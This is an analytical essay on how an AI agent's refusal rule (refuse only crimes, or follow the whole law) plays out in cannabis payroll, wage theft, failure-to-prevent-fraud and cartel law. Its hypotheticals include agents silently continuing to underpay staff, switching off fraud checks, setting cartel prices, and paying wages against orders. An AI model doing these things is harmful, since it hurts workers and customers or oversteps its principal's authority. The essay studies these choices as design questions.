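Suppose an AI agent handles payroll, ordering and payments for a cannabis shop in Denver. Colorado voters legalized recreational cannabis in 2012, and licensed shops have sold it to adults aged 21 or over since 2014. This shop has separate state licences for recreational and medical sales. In May 2026 it filed a complete application to register its medical business with the DEA.

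An agent that refuses only what Colorado law makes a crime can do the whole job. It orders from licensed growers and pays them and the staff. It would refuse to buy from an unlicensed grower.

An agent that followed only federal law would have refused nearly all of this work in March 2026. Buying cannabis to resell is possession with intent to distribute. Paying the clerks who sell it could count as aiding the crime, because it helps the sales continue. Paying them from the proceeds could count as money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Since the April rule, the agent can work for the medical business while the application is pending, but not for the recreational one.

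A developer who tells the agent to read both laws still has to decide how to combine them. The agent could refuse whatever is a crime under either law, or only what is a crime under both. The table shows how this choice affects the agent's work. Each row after the second describes a possible change from the position in late November 2026.

| Situation | Reads Colorado law | Reads federal law | Refuses a crime under either | Refuses only a crime under both |
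|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Does all the work | Refuses all cannabis work | Refuses all cannabis work | Does all the work |
| Late November 2026 | Does all the work | Medical only | Medical only | Does all the work |
| Colorado bans recreational sales | Medical only | Medical only | Medical only | Medical only |
| Colorado suspends the medical licence | Recreational only | Refuses all cannabis work | Refuses all cannabis work | Recreational only |
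| The court reverses the April rule | Does all the work | Refuses all cannabis work | Refuses all cannabis work | Does all the work |
| The DEA moves all marijuana to Schedule III | Does all the work | Medical only | Medical only | Does all the work |

Suspending the state medical licence affects every column because the April rule ties federal registration to state licensing. If a state suspends or revokes a medical licence, the matching DEA registration is suspended automatically. A business whose DEA application is pending also needs a valid state licence to keep operating. Even an agent that considered only federal law would therefore have to monitor decisions by Colorado's licensing officials.

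The table also assumes that the shop's suppliers are compliant. In guidance issued on 30 October, the DEA told applicants to deal only with businesses that had registered or applied on time, and to have compliant supply chains by 29 November. Three companies challenged the guidance. One of them, Standard Wellness Utah, said it stood to lose about $275,900 in average monthly sales, according to National Law Review's *Back to the Deadline* (2026).

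On 25 November the appeals court temporarily paused the restriction for businesses that had applied on time. National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026) notes that the pause protects a shop's purchases from a late applicant but does not permit the late applicant to manufacture. If the agent orders cannabis oil from such a supplier, the shop's purchase is temporarily protected, but the supplier may be breaking federal law. As with the heroin purchase in Portland, the answer depends on whether the rule covers helping with someone else's crime. The order also does not expressly cover businesses that have already registered, so if the DEA approved the shop's application, the agent would have to check whether the shop was still protected.

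The deadline itself is open to dispute, so a supplier that applied on 29 June could be considered either on time or late. Under the DEA's guidance, the last day for a timely application was 26 June. Manatt's *DOJ Reclassifies Medical Marijuana, Launches Broader Rescheduling and Federal Registration Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, put the deadline at 29 June because the 60th day fell on a Saturday.

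Payroll is even harder to divide. If a clerk sells medical products in the morning and recreational ones in the afternoon, and the shop pays wages from one account, an agent that follows federal law cannot simply pay wages for the medical sales alone. It would need separate accounts and records of who sold what. Even then it might be unsure, because Manatt notes that the April order leaves it largely unclear how regulators will treat businesses in both markets.

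The literal wording of a crime-only rule supports refusing anything that is a crime under either state or federal law, because a federal crime is a crime in Denver too. But the agent would then refuse to pay a shop clerk for selling recreational cannabis, even though the clerk has already done the work and the shop owes the wages. Colorado licenses these sales, the federal government taxes them, and federal prosecutors mostly leave them alone.

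A developer who finds this unreasonable could tell the agent to follow state law whenever it conflicts with federal law. If the exception applied to every subject, any state could free agents from a federal criminal prohibition by passing a more permissive law. If it applied only to cannabis, the developer would have started a list of exceptions that somebody would have to keep up to date.

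## When does a company's failure to act become a crime?

An AI agent that refused to pay the clerk at the Denver cannabis shop would avoid helping with a federal crime. But it might help the shop commit a state crime, because Colorado treats an employer's wilful refusal to pay wages as theft. That crime is an omission, or a failure to act. Most crimes are acts, and the criminal law generally punishes omissions only when someone had a legal duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed a child.

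Legislators have recently made more omissions by companies criminal. Employers in several countries can now go to prison for deliberately underpaying staff, and a large organisation in the UK can commit a crime by failing to prevent fraud. An agent under a crime-only rule refuses an order only if carrying it out would be a crime. This rule is harder to apply to these offences because refusing an order is also an omission.

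### How workers normally recover unpaid wages

The law usually treats unpaid wages as a debt. The worker can sue for the money or complain to a labour agency, which may order the employer to pay. In Australia, a Fair Work Ombudsman inspector who believes an employer has underpaid someone can issue a compliance notice, which requires the employer to work out the shortfall and pay it. If the employer ignores the notice, the Ombudsman can ask a court for a civil penalty. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *2025 to 2026 litigation outcomes* lists a penalty of A$33,522 for ignoring a notice and another of A$10,500 for ignoring a notice and failing to provide a pay slip.

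Deliberate underpayment can lead to the same kind of case. *Underpaying director who lacked contrition hit with $35k fine* (Tse, 2026) describes the case of David Blumentals, the sole director of an IT company that underpaid 16 workers by A$148,812 between October 2021 and December 2022. A court ordered him to repay the money personally and imposed a penalty of A$35,308, about a quarter of what the workers had lost. The judge found that he had acted deliberately, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *IT company director ordered to personally rectify almost $150,000 in deliberate underpayments* (2026). A court had already ruled in 2019 that another worker at a company he controlled had been underpaid A$9,604. The underpayment of the 16 workers ended two years before Australia's federal offence began.

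When an employer withholds pay it owes, people who want to treat this as a crime call it wage theft. The term does not cover rival employers who agree to keep pay low, which is a matter for cartel law.

### California and New York

Since 1 January 2022, California prosecutors have been able to charge the intentional theft of wages as grand theft. The employer must have taken more than $950 from one employee, or more than $2,350 in total from two or more, within 12 months. It must have used unlawful means and known that the workers were legally owed the money. The maximum sentence is three years.

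New York added wage theft to its definition of larceny in September 2023. The definition now covers an employer who hires someone and then does not pay the minimum wage and overtime, or the promised wage if that is higher. As with any larceny, prosecutors must also prove an intent to deprive someone of property or to appropriate it. They can combine the underpayments of a whole workforce into one charge, and the sentence depends on the total. Larceny of $1,000 or less is normally a misdemeanour, while larceny of more than $1 million carries up to 25 years in prison.

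Both states already treated some failures to pay wages as crimes. In California, an employer who was able to pay wages but wilfully refused after the worker demanded them was guilty of a misdemeanour. New York's labour law had criminal penalties, and in 2015 a court jailed the owner of several Papa John's pizza franchises for 60 days for failing to pay wages. Wilful breaches of the federal minimum wage and overtime rules have been crimes since 1938, although a first conviction cannot lead to prison.

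A crime-only agent would therefore have had to refuse most deliberate underpayment in both states even before the reforms, which mainly increased the possible sentences. Local district attorneys usually decide whether to use the new provisions, so enforcement can vary by county.

Other legislatures have passed similar laws. Rhode Island made knowing and wilful underpayment of more than $1,500 a felony from 2024. In March 2025 New Zealand made it theft for an employer to intentionally fail to pay wages without a reasonable excuse.

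### Australia's state and federal offences

Queensland and Victoria passed wage theft laws in 2020. Queensland extended the offence of stealing in its Criminal Code to employers, with a maximum of 10 years in prison. Victoria created a separate offence of dishonestly withholding employee entitlements, which took effect in July 2021 and carried the same maximum.

In *Wage theft laws, offences and penalties in Australia*, Morandin (2022) reported Australia's first criminal wage theft case. Victoria's wage inspectorate filed 94 charges against a restaurant business and its officer for allegedly withholding just over A$7,000 from four young workers.

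The federal offence took effect on 1 January 2025. The *Fair Work Legislation Amendment (Closing Loopholes) Act 2023* added it as section 327A of the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment statute. An employer commits the offence if the Fair Work Act or an instrument made under it requires a payment, and the employer's conduct results in the employee not receiving the full amount on time. The most common such instrument is an award, which sets minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation. Conduct includes omissions, so an employer can commit the offence by not paying.

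Prosecutors must prove that the employer intended both the conduct and the failure to pay. They do not have to prove dishonesty, which prosecutors in Victoria had to prove. They also do not have to prove what the employer believed about its duty to pay, but an employer that thought it was paying in full did not intend to underpay. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Criminalising wage underpayments and other issues* (2024) confirms that the offence does not cover honest mistakes.

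An individual can receive up to 10 years in prison, a fine, or both. For a company, the maximum fine is three times the underpayment or 25,000 penalty units, whichever is greater. A penalty unit is a sum the government adjusts for inflation. The federal employment department, DEWR, put 25,000 units at A$7.825 million when parliament passed the law, and DLA Piper's *Wage theft is now a criminal offence in Australia* gives A$8.25 million after the unit rose. If an employer underpays someone repeatedly as part of one course of conduct, the court treats the underpayments as a single offence and adds up the amounts.

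The federal offence does not cover entitlements that come only from a contract, according to DEWR. Suppose an award requires A$30 an hour, the contract promises A$35, and the employer deliberately pays A$32. The worker can sue for the missing A$3, but the employer has not committed the offence. In New York, the law also covers the promised wage, so the same deliberate underpayment could be larceny.

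The type of employer also matters. Unincorporated businesses in five states commit the offence if they intentionally withhold wages, but not if they withhold pension contributions or long service leave (Fordham and Lovett, *Employment Law*, 2025).

Other provisions protect employers from prosecution without making the underpayment lawful. Only the federal prosecution service and the federal police can bring a case. The Ombudsman cannot refer an employer to them if the employer reported itself and signed a cooperation agreement, or if it has fewer than 15 employees and followed a voluntary code on paying wages. An agent checking whether an order is a crime should ignore these protections, just as it should ignore the limits on federal marijuana enforcement.

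There is little sign that anyone has used the federal offence. The website Justiico reports that very little has happened since the offence began, though an official count would be stronger evidence. The Fair Work Ombudsman was still using civil penalties in August 2026, against a plumber who had allegedly paid a migrant worker nothing for a year (*Melbourne plumber allegedly paid migrant worker no wages for a year*, 2026). The maximum penalty was A$187,800 for each serious contravention. That figure matches the penalty unit value that applied before the November 2024 increase, so the alleged conduct probably predates the offence.

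### Should underpaying workers be a crime?

Supporters of criminalization argue mainly that it would deter underpayment and treat it like other kinds of theft. A restaurant can call the police if a waiter takes A$500 from the till, but a waiter whose employer keeps A$500 of their wages has traditionally had to recover it as a debt. DEWR's *Criminalising wage underpayments and reforming civil penalties* adds that employers who underpay have an unfair advantage over businesses that follow the law. It cites a government taskforce that thought the scale of underpayment showed that the existing maximum penalties were too low.

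Others doubt that higher penalties would change much. Stephen Clibborn, an employment relations researcher quoted in The New Daily (2020), called it a "discredited assumption" that higher penalties directly reduce wage theft. He thought employers comply when they expect to be caught, and wanted more money for inspectors. SmartCompany's *Wage theft is rampant in Australia* also casts doubt on whether criminal penalties would make more employers comply, although a Senate inquiry in 2022 had made criminalization the first of its 19 recommendations.

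Research on civil penalties in the United States partly supports both sides. The political scientist Daniel Galvin found in 2016 that stronger penalties could reduce minimum wage violations, but that the effect depended on the law's design and whether officials enforced it. A criminal offence that nobody prosecutes is therefore unlikely to deter many employers.

Benjamin Levin, an American criminal law professor, raises a different objection in *Wage Theft Criminalization* (2021). He argues that supporters have not explained what separates wage theft from harsh but lawful treatment of workers. Calling one practice theft may make others look legitimate, such as paying the full legal minimum when it is too little to live on. Levin also thinks people who want to reduce inequality should be wary of using prosecutors and prisons to solve a workplace problem, because mass incarceration has done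 so much harm to poor communities.

Supporters of prosecution, such as Terri Gerstein, who used to lead labour enforcement for New York's attorney general, reply that criminal cases suit serious and repeated abuses, with civil enforcement for the rest. They also point out that prosecutors already charge workers who steal from employers. Levin could answer that this disparity should be fixed by prosecuting fewer workers. But the reply to his point about legitimacy is stronger, because a worker can claim unpaid wages and still campaign for a higher minimum wage.

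Levin's argument is a problem for a crime-only rule whether or not he is right. A legislator could agree with him that withholding wages is seriously wrong but vote against making it a crime because they think prison is the wrong response. If enough legislators did so, an agent following the crime-only rule would be free to help employers withhold wages, even though nobody in the debate had defended the practice.

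### A payroll agent that rounds down hours

Suppose a company that runs cafés in Sydney uses an AI agent for payroll. New South Wales had no specific wage theft offence at the end of 2024. The award minimum is A$30 an hour, and the company has 40 employees who each work five shifts of 7 hours 50 minutes a week. A manager tells the agent to round every shift down to the nearest half-hour. Each employee loses A$10 a shift, which saves the company A$2,000 a week.

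On Friday 27 December 2024, underpaying the staff is a civil contravention, so an agent that refuses only crimes can carry out the order. On Friday 3 January 2025, it is a federal crime if the company intends to underpay them, and the agent must refuse. The staff did some of the work for the January payday in December, but the underpayment happened after the offence took effect. An agent that follows the whole law refuses the order on both dates.

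If the manager wrongly believes the award allows rounding, the company lacks the intention that the offence requires, even if the agent has calculated the A$10 shortfall. It is unclear whether the agent's knowledge should count. The human comparison from O'Keefe's work does not settle this, because a junior payroll clerk can know about an underpayment that the company does not intend.

Clayton Utz's *Watch out! Jail time now in play for wage thieves* explains that prosecutors can use a company's culture to prove its intention. An agent that sees only one instruction may have little evidence of that culture. A manager who never checks the award could be careless, or could work for a company that encourages managers not to check.

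If the agent tells the manager about the shortfall and the manager repeats the order, it is much harder to call the underpayment an honest mistake. Fordham and Lovett note that an employer that discovers an error and fails to correct it could face prosecution, and that payroll staff can also be liable. By warning the manager, the agent turns the next order into one it must refuse. If the agent says nothing, it can keep underpaying the staff without breaking a crime-only rule. That rule only requires the agent to refuse crimes, so a developer would have to add a duty to report the shortfall.

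An agent that reports every shortfall it finds may still be unsure whether one exists. *Wage theft as a criminal offence* (2024), an article in the legal magazine Precedent, points out that employers and workers can disagree about which job classification in an award applies. If the cafés pay a cook at the rate for a kitchen hand, the agent can't tell whether that is a shortfall without knowing what work the cook actually does.

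### The UK's failure-to-prevent-fraud offence

A company that fails to prevent fraud has not necessarily intended anything. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes it liable for a fraud that somebody else commits. The offence applies across the UK, and a conviction requires all of these elements:

- **Large organisation.** The company or partnership met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: turnover above £36 million, total assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures cover the whole group.
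- **Associated person.** The person who committed the fraud was an employee, agent or subsidiary, or performed services for the organisation or on its behalf.
- **Listed offence.** The fraud is on a list in the act, which includes fraud by false representation, false accounting and cheating the public revenue. Helping someone commit a listed offence also counts.
- **Intended benefit.** The person meant to benefit the organisation, or a client to whom the person was providing services on its behalf.

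The organisation has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. It has to prove this only to the civil standard. The fine is unlimited in England and Wales.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the offence, gives an example of intended benefit in its guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). A salesperson lies to customers to earn more commission. The salesperson cares only about the commission, but earns it by increasing the company's sales, so a court can infer an intention to benefit the company. The company does not have to receive any money.

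The salesperson's fraud was already a crime. Under the new offence, the company also commits a crime if it did not have reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, explains in *New 'failure to prevent fraud' offence* that a company was previously liable for fraud only if there was evidence of wrongdoing at a senior level. Prosecutors now do not need to show that any senior manager ordered the fraud or knew about it. Nor do they have to charge the salesperson, as long as they can prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

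Parliament first used this model for bribery. Mondaq's *The Compliance Conundrum*, a legal briefing, explains that companies used to be criminally liable for bribes only if the person responsible represented the company's "directing mind and will". In a large company, the person who paid a bribe was often too junior to meet that test. The Bribery Act 2010 made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery on its behalf, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures to prevent it. In 2017, Parliament extended the model to helping others evade tax, and later to fraud.

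According to the briefing, the bribery offence produced fewer cases than people expected, but it allowed several important prosecutions that would have failed under the old test. These cases can be slow. BCL Solicitors' *What Is To Come From The SFO In 2026* (2026) describes a case opened in 2025 by the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery. The SFO accuses an insurance broker of failing to prevent bribes to officials in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016.

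The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025, almost ten months after the Home Office published its guidance. Clifford Chance's *UK prosecutors update corporate prosecution guidance* (2025) quoted the head of the Serious Fraud Office warning companies to "get their house in order or be ready to face investigation". Warlow and Clegg's *The Failure To Prevent Fraud Offence* (2026) reported no charges or confirmed investigations by March 2026. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case after the first year, and none seems to have become public by early December 2026.

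This does not show that prosecutors have lost interest, because the offence does not cover earlier frauds and large investigations take years. Clifford Chance also notes that prosecutors gained an alternative on 29 June 2026, when new rules made it easier to hold companies liable for any crime by a senior manager. For some frauds, that may be simpler than using the new offence. Private individuals and companies can bring cases too. Warlow and Clegg point out that these cases do not need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the Crown Prosecution Service, whereas bribery cases do.

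### A compliance agent that stops checking for fraud

Suppose a British company sells solar panels on credit. Its AI agent compares the income on each loan application with the customer's payslips and blocks any that do not match. The company has 400 employees and a turnover of £60 million, and had similar figures the year before. The sales director, who knows of no fraud, tells the agent to switch off the checks because they slow down sales and the director wants to meet a quarterly target.

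A salesperson later changes a customer's income from £18,000 to £38,000 so the lender will approve the loan. The salesperson commits fraud by false representation, intending the company to make the sale. The table shows when the company would also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, assuming it had no other reasonable procedures.

| Agent switches off checks | Salesperson commits fraud | Company is large | Company commits the offence |
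|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | Yes | No |
| 20 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 September 2025 | Never | Yes | No |
| 3 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 | No | No |

The agent does the same thing in every row, and has to decide before it knows whether anyone will commit fraud. In the second row, it obeys the order before the offence exists. The company still commits the offence in September, because the offence depends on whether the company had reasonable procedures when the salesperson committed the fraud. An agent that checks the law only when it acts would miss this. To catch it, the agent would also have to review the effects of its earlier actions whenever the law changed.

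The last row depends on the company's accounts. A company with a turnover of £40 million, assets of £17 million and 240 employees is not large, because it meets only one of the three conditions. If its assets rise to £19 million by the end of the year, it will be large for the next financial year. The order to switch off the checks and the risk to the lender would be the same in both years.

Even after 1 September 2025, a literal crime-only rule may never require the agent to refuse. The Home Office says the offence does not make individuals liable for failing to prevent fraud. A human employee who switched off the checks without meaning to help a fraudster would therefore commit no crime, and nor would an agent judged by the same standard. An employee who switched off the checks to help with a particular fraud would commit a crime, but helping with fraud was already a crime before that date.

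A developer could close this gap by telling the agent to refuse anything that contributes to a crime by the company. The agent would then have to estimate how likely fraud is. Suppose one application in 500 is fraudulent. A company that receives 1,000 applications a month should expect about two frauds in that time, so switching off the checks is very likely to lead to an offence. If it receives only 10 a month, the chance of a fraud in any month is about 2%. The developer would have to choose how much risk is too much, because the criminal law does not set a percentage.

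The agent would also have to judge whether the remaining procedures were reasonable. If the lender checks every payslip again and the company audits its salespeople each week, the agent's own check may add little. Only a court can decide whether the company has a defence, and it could accept or reject one whether or not the company followed the Home Office guidance.

If the agent itself changes the customer's income figure and no human knows, the company might escape this offence. The offence requires a fraud by an associated person, and an AI system is not a legal person. A crime-only rule that treats the agent as a human would still require it to refuse to change the figure, since a human who did the same thing dishonestly would commit fraud. Yet the rule would allow the agent to switch off the check that would have caught someone else changing the figure.

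### When refusing does not prevent the omission

Refusing can make an omission worse. If the payroll agent in Sydney refuses to run the payroll because of the rounding order, each employee is short by A$1,175 that week instead of A$50. Across the 40 employees, the shortfall rises from A$2,000 to A$47,000. The larger shortfall may not be a crime, since the company may not have intended it, but it leaves the staff worse off.

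To prevent the underpayment, the agent has to pay the full wages against the manager's order or persuade someone else in the company to authorise them. Refusing to round the hours prevents it only if the agent already has permission to pay the unrounded amount. A rule about what an agent should refuse does not permit it to spend its principal's money on something the principal has forbidden.

The solar panel company could avoid a refusal by changing how it gives the order. Suppose the agent uses a payslip-checking service that expires on 30 September unless the agent renews it. If the manager tells the agent to cancel the service today, the agent can refuse. If the manager tells it not to renew, refusing would mean buying another year against instructions. Following either order would end the fraud checks, but only the first requires the agent to do anything.

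An agent that follows the whole law has the same problem if all it can do is refuse. A developer could let agents carry out their principals' legal duties without permission, but an agent that can make payments against orders has much more power than one that can only decline a task. It could also do more damage if it misread an award and overpaid hundreds of people. A more limited solution would require the agent to warn someone with authority before the payday or the renewal date, and to keep a record of the warning. The company could still choose to underpay its staff or go without fraud checks, but it could not later claim that it had not been warned.

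## How has price-fixing moved between civil penalties and criminal law?

A cartel is a group of competing businesses that agree not to compete. The members may fix prices, divide up customers or territories, limit production, or decide in advance who will win a tender (bid rigging). Most countries with a competition law prohibit all of this. Countries differ on whether it is also a crime, and several legislatures have changed their law on this point. In most of these changes the agreement was unlawful both before and after, so an AI agent that follows the whole law would have refused to help throughout, while an agent that refuses only crimes would have changed its response when the law changed.

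### Australia and New Zealand

Price-fixing has been unlawful in Australia since the Trade Practices Act 1974, but for 35 years the penalties were civil. The *Trade Practices Amendment (Cartel Conduct and Other Measures) Act 2009* added criminal offences from 24 July 2009, with up to 10 years in prison for individuals. It also kept parallel civil prohibitions, as Round and Agarwal (2010) explain in *The Criminalization of Serious Cartel Conduct in Australia*. The same price-fixing agreement can therefore now lead to a civil or a criminal case.

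Suppose two wholesalers sell pool chlorine in Brisbane. One charges A$80 a drum and the other would normally charge A$72. In May 2008 their directors agree not to undercut each other. The manager of the cheaper firm tells its pricing agent about the agreement and orders it to match the rival's price every Monday. The firm sells 1,000 drums a week, so its customers pay an extra A$8,000 a week.

In June 2008, setting the agreed price of A$80 breaches the Trade Practices Act but isn't a crime, so an agent that refuses only crimes can do it, while an agent that follows the whole law refuses. If the manager gives the same order in June 2010, both agents must refuse, even though the agreement is older than the offence. Mondaq's *The Criminalisation Of Cartels* warned businesses at the time that carrying out an old agreement after 24 July 2009 could also be a crime.

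Criminalization changed the label on price-fixing and exposed the people involved to prison, but it barely changed the firm's financial risk. Bright Law's *Anti-cartel law passed* notes that the maximum criminal fines for companies copied the existing civil maximums: the greater of A$10 million or three times the benefit from the cartel, or 10% of annual turnover if nobody can work out the benefit. The chlorine customers also lost the same A$8,000 a week in both years.

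The agent also needs to know about the agreement. Matching a competitor's price is lawful as long as each firm decides for itself, so if the manager says only "match their price", the agent has no reason to refuse in either year. A firm could therefore get its agent to cooperate by not telling it about the agreement. A human employee who received only that instruction would not commit the Australian offence, which requires the accused to know or believe that the arrangement is a cartel.

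New Zealand took longer than Australia to move from civil to criminal penalties. A bill introduced in 2011 included a criminal offence, but the government removed the offence in 2015, and parliament passed a new version in 2019. Since 8 April 2021, intentional price-fixing, market sharing or output restriction has carried up to seven years in prison.

### The British offence and the problem of dishonesty

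The Enterprise Act 2002 made cartels a crime in the UK from 2003, with a maximum of five years in prison. The offence applies only to individuals, while companies face large fines under separate civil rules. It originally covered anyone who "dishonestly agrees" with others to make or carry out one of the listed arrangements, according to the wording quoted by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2015).

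In English criminal law at the time, conduct was dishonest if ordinary reasonable people would consider it so and the defendant realised that they would. A jury therefore had to answer a question about public morality to decide whether a defendant had committed the crime. An AI agent in London in 2010 that refused only crimes would have had to predict the jury's answer before deciding whether to set a cartel's prices.

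Prosecutors struggled to persuade juries. *Strengthening the Design of Criminal Cartel Offences*, a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's assessment of university research, counted only three convictions up to that point, all resulting from a plea bargain in the United States. In June 2015 a jury unanimously acquitted two former executives, Nicholas Stringer and Clive Dean, over a water tank cartel. A third man, Peter Snee, had already pleaded guilty. According to CMS Law-Now's *Businessmen acquitted of cartel offence* (2015), the prosecution failed to convince the jury that Stringer and Dean had acted dishonestly.

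By then Parliament had already removed the dishonesty requirement through the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. The change took effect on 1 April 2014, but only for agreements made on or after that date, as WilmerHale's *Important Changes to the UK’s Competition Regime* (2014) points out. In Australia the agent has to know the date on which it carries out the agreement, and in the UK it also has to know when the parties made it. If two firms agreed their prices in March 2014 and their agents applied them in May, prosecutors still had to prove dishonesty.

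The new version replaced the moral test with exceptions for openness. There is no offence if the parties tell customers about the arrangement before they buy, or publish the details in an official gazette before carrying it out. A person also has a defence if, before making the agreement, they took reasonable steps to have its nature disclosed to a professional legal adviser for advice. The wording does not require them to follow the advice. An agent that refuses only crimes could therefore make a price-fixing plan permissible under its rule by publishing the details in the London Gazette, although the plan would still break the civil rules and the companies could still be fined.

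Conversely, CMS Law-Now notes that the new offence may cover arrangements that companies could justify under the civil regime, for instance because they benefit consumers. An agent that refuses only crimes might then have to refuse something that is not even a civil breach, although its rule is supposed to set a minimum.

Removing the dishonesty requirement has not produced many cases. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, said it intended to bring at least one prosecution a year, according to Ashurst's *The UK criminal cartel offence*. One more executive, from a cartel in concrete drainage products, pleaded guilty under the old wording and received a suspended sentence in 2017. No prosecution under the new wording seems to have become public. The Competition Law Association's *United Kingdom National Report* (2018) described the powers against individuals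 as underused and recommended relying instead on disqualification, which stops people from serving as company directors.

### Does the public think price-fixing is a crime?

One argument for having AI agents refuse only crimes is that criminal law identifies the conduct people broadly agree is seriously wrong. If so, an agent that refuses crimes is applying a shared moral judgment, and when the law changes what counts as a crime, that judgment has presumably changed too. Price-fixing is a good test of this argument because researchers have asked the public about it before and after a change in the law.

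*Survey of Public Attitudes to Price-Fixing and Cartel Enforcement in Britain* (Stephan, 2007) found that people understood price-fixing to be harmful and thought it should be punished. They strongly supported high fines for companies and public naming of offenders. But only about 1 in 10 thought the individuals responsible should go to prison, even though price-fixing had been an offence punishable by prison for almost four years. Only about 6 in 10 considered it dishonest.

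The 6 in 10 figure helps explain the trouble with juries, because prosecutors needed near-agreement on a point that divided the public. An English jury of twelve can convict by a majority of ten. If jurors were a random sample of a population in which 60% think price-fixing is dishonest, there would be about an 8% chance that at least ten of them held that view at the start of the trial. Real jurors, however, hear evidence and influence each other, and secret meetings may look worse to them than price-fixing described in a survey question.

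Stephan repeated the exercise in 2014 in Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States. *Survey of Public Attitudes to Price Fixing in the UK, Germany, Italy* (2015) reported similar attitudes across the four countries, even though they enforce the law very differently. People in all four strongly expected businesses to set their prices independently. Yet American law made price-fixing a felony with up to ten years in prison, while German law treated most of it as an administrative offence and reserved the criminal law mainly for bid rigging. Since public opinion was similar in both countries, it does not seem to explain why their laws classified price-fixing differently.

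British support for imprisoning price-fixers had risen significantly since 2007, but respondents still saw price-fixing as less serious than traditional crime and some other corporate wrongdoing. A significant proportion did think it comparable to fraud, according to the University of East Anglia (2015), where Stephan worked. The public might have been coming to agree with the law, or the rise might equally reflect the 2008 financial crisis, which made people angrier with business. Two surveys seven years apart are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

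The surveys show that most people think price-fixing is wrong and want it punished. A supporter of the crime-only rule could cite this shared judgment, but it supports prohibiting price-fixing, which was already prohibited before it became a crime. The surveys offer much less support for criminalizing it. *Why do people think price fixing is unfair*, which reports experimental surveys of Americans between 2018 and 2021, suggests that attitudes depend on whether people perceive the pricing as unfair. A civil ban can express that perception just as well as a criminal offence.

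Parliament's reform is the strongest evidence against the claim. For eleven years the British offence did depend on shared moral judgment, because it required proof of dishonesty. Parliament then removed that requirement because it blamed it for the small number of prosecutions.

### How pricing offences left the criminal law

The Netherlands moved in the opposite direction. A 1993 decree banned price-fixing between competitors, and prosecutors could take violations to criminal court as economic offences. On 1 January 1998, a new Competition Act replaced the old system with a general ban, modelled on European law, on agreements that restrict competition. A specialist authority enforced the ban with administrative fines of up to 10% of a company's turnover.

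The Dutch law that decriminalized price-fixing from January 1998 also widened the prohibition and gave it to an authority that would enforce it more actively than prosecutors had. An AI agent that refused only crimes would have declined to set prices for a Dutch cartel in December 1997 but been free to help a month later, even though the government was starting to take cartels more seriously.

Canada's 2009 amendments to its competition law moved different practices in different directions. Until 12 March 2009, it was a crime for a supplier to stop dealing with a shop because the shop's prices were too low. Price maintenance, which includes this conduct, has since been a civil matter, and the Competition Tribunal can intervene only if the practice harms competition. Parliament also repealed the offences of price discrimination (charging competing customers different prices) and predatory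 pricing (selling very cheaply to drive out a rival). Both can still be unlawful if a dominant company uses them to harm competition.

Suppose a Canadian boot manufacturer tells its AI agent to stop supplying a shop that sells its C$200 boots for C$150. An agent that refuses only crimes would have to refuse in February 2009 but could carry out the order in April, after decriminalization. An agent that follows the whole law would also have to refuse in February, but in April it would have to work out whether cutting off the shop is likely to harm competition, which depends on the manufacturer's market share and on what else shoppers can buy. The order is probably lawful if the manufacturer is one of forty, but it may well be unlawful if the manufacturer dominates the market.

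The same amendments made the law on core cartels harsher. From March 2010, prosecutors no longer had to prove that a price-fixing agreement lessened competition "unduly", and the maximum sentence rose from five years to 14. The amendments moved other agreements between competitors, such as a joint venture that limits competition as a side effect, to a new civil provision.

The rewritten offence covered agreements about what competitors sell. The Competition Bureau, which investigates cartels in Canada, said in 2020 that the offence did not cover agreements about what competitors buy, including labour, so employers who agreed to hold down pay faced only the civil provision. Parliament then added an offence for employers, which took effect on 23 June 2023. Employers that are not part of the same corporate group now commit a crime if they agree to fix wages or other terms of employment, or agree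 not to solicit or hire each other's staff (a no-poach agreement). They do not otherwise have to be competitors, so a bakery and a garage that agree to pay their cleaners no more than C$18 an hour can commit the offence.

### How the United States began prosecuting wage-fixing without a new law

American prosecutors made a similar change without Congress amending the law. In October 2016 the US Department of Justice announced in a press release, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Release Guidance for Human Resource Professionals*, that "going forward" it intended to investigate "naked" wage-fixing and no-poach agreements as crimes. An agreement is naked if it is not a necessary part of a legitimate collaboration.

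This was possible because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, covers every agreement in restraint of trade and makes any violation a felony. Courts have narrowed it to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by their actual effects on competition, but treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. The Justice Department can enforce the statute through civil or criminal cases, and by long-standing policy it brings criminal cases only for per se violations. Its policy therefore largely determines which violations are treated as crimes.

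Two law firms described the announcement in ways that seem to conflict but are both right. Seyfarth's *Antitrust Guidance for HR Professionals Raises Prospect of Criminal Prosecutions* (2016) called the guidance "not a change in law". Weil's *From Capped Pay to Locked Away* says the department did not treat standalone agreements of this kind as criminal conduct before 2016. An agent told to refuse "what is currently a crime" would have needed to know whether to go by the law itself or by how the department enforced it.

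The first criminal wage-fixing case was against Neeraj Jindal, who owned a company in Texas that supplied physical therapists to patients at home, and John Rodgers, its clinical director. According to the indictment, Jindal texted at least four competitors in March 2017 about cutting the rate for therapist assistants to $45, and asked, "What are your thoughts if we all collectively do it together?" The defendants argued that they had at most fixed wages, that this was not price-fixing, and that they had no fair warning that it was a crime.

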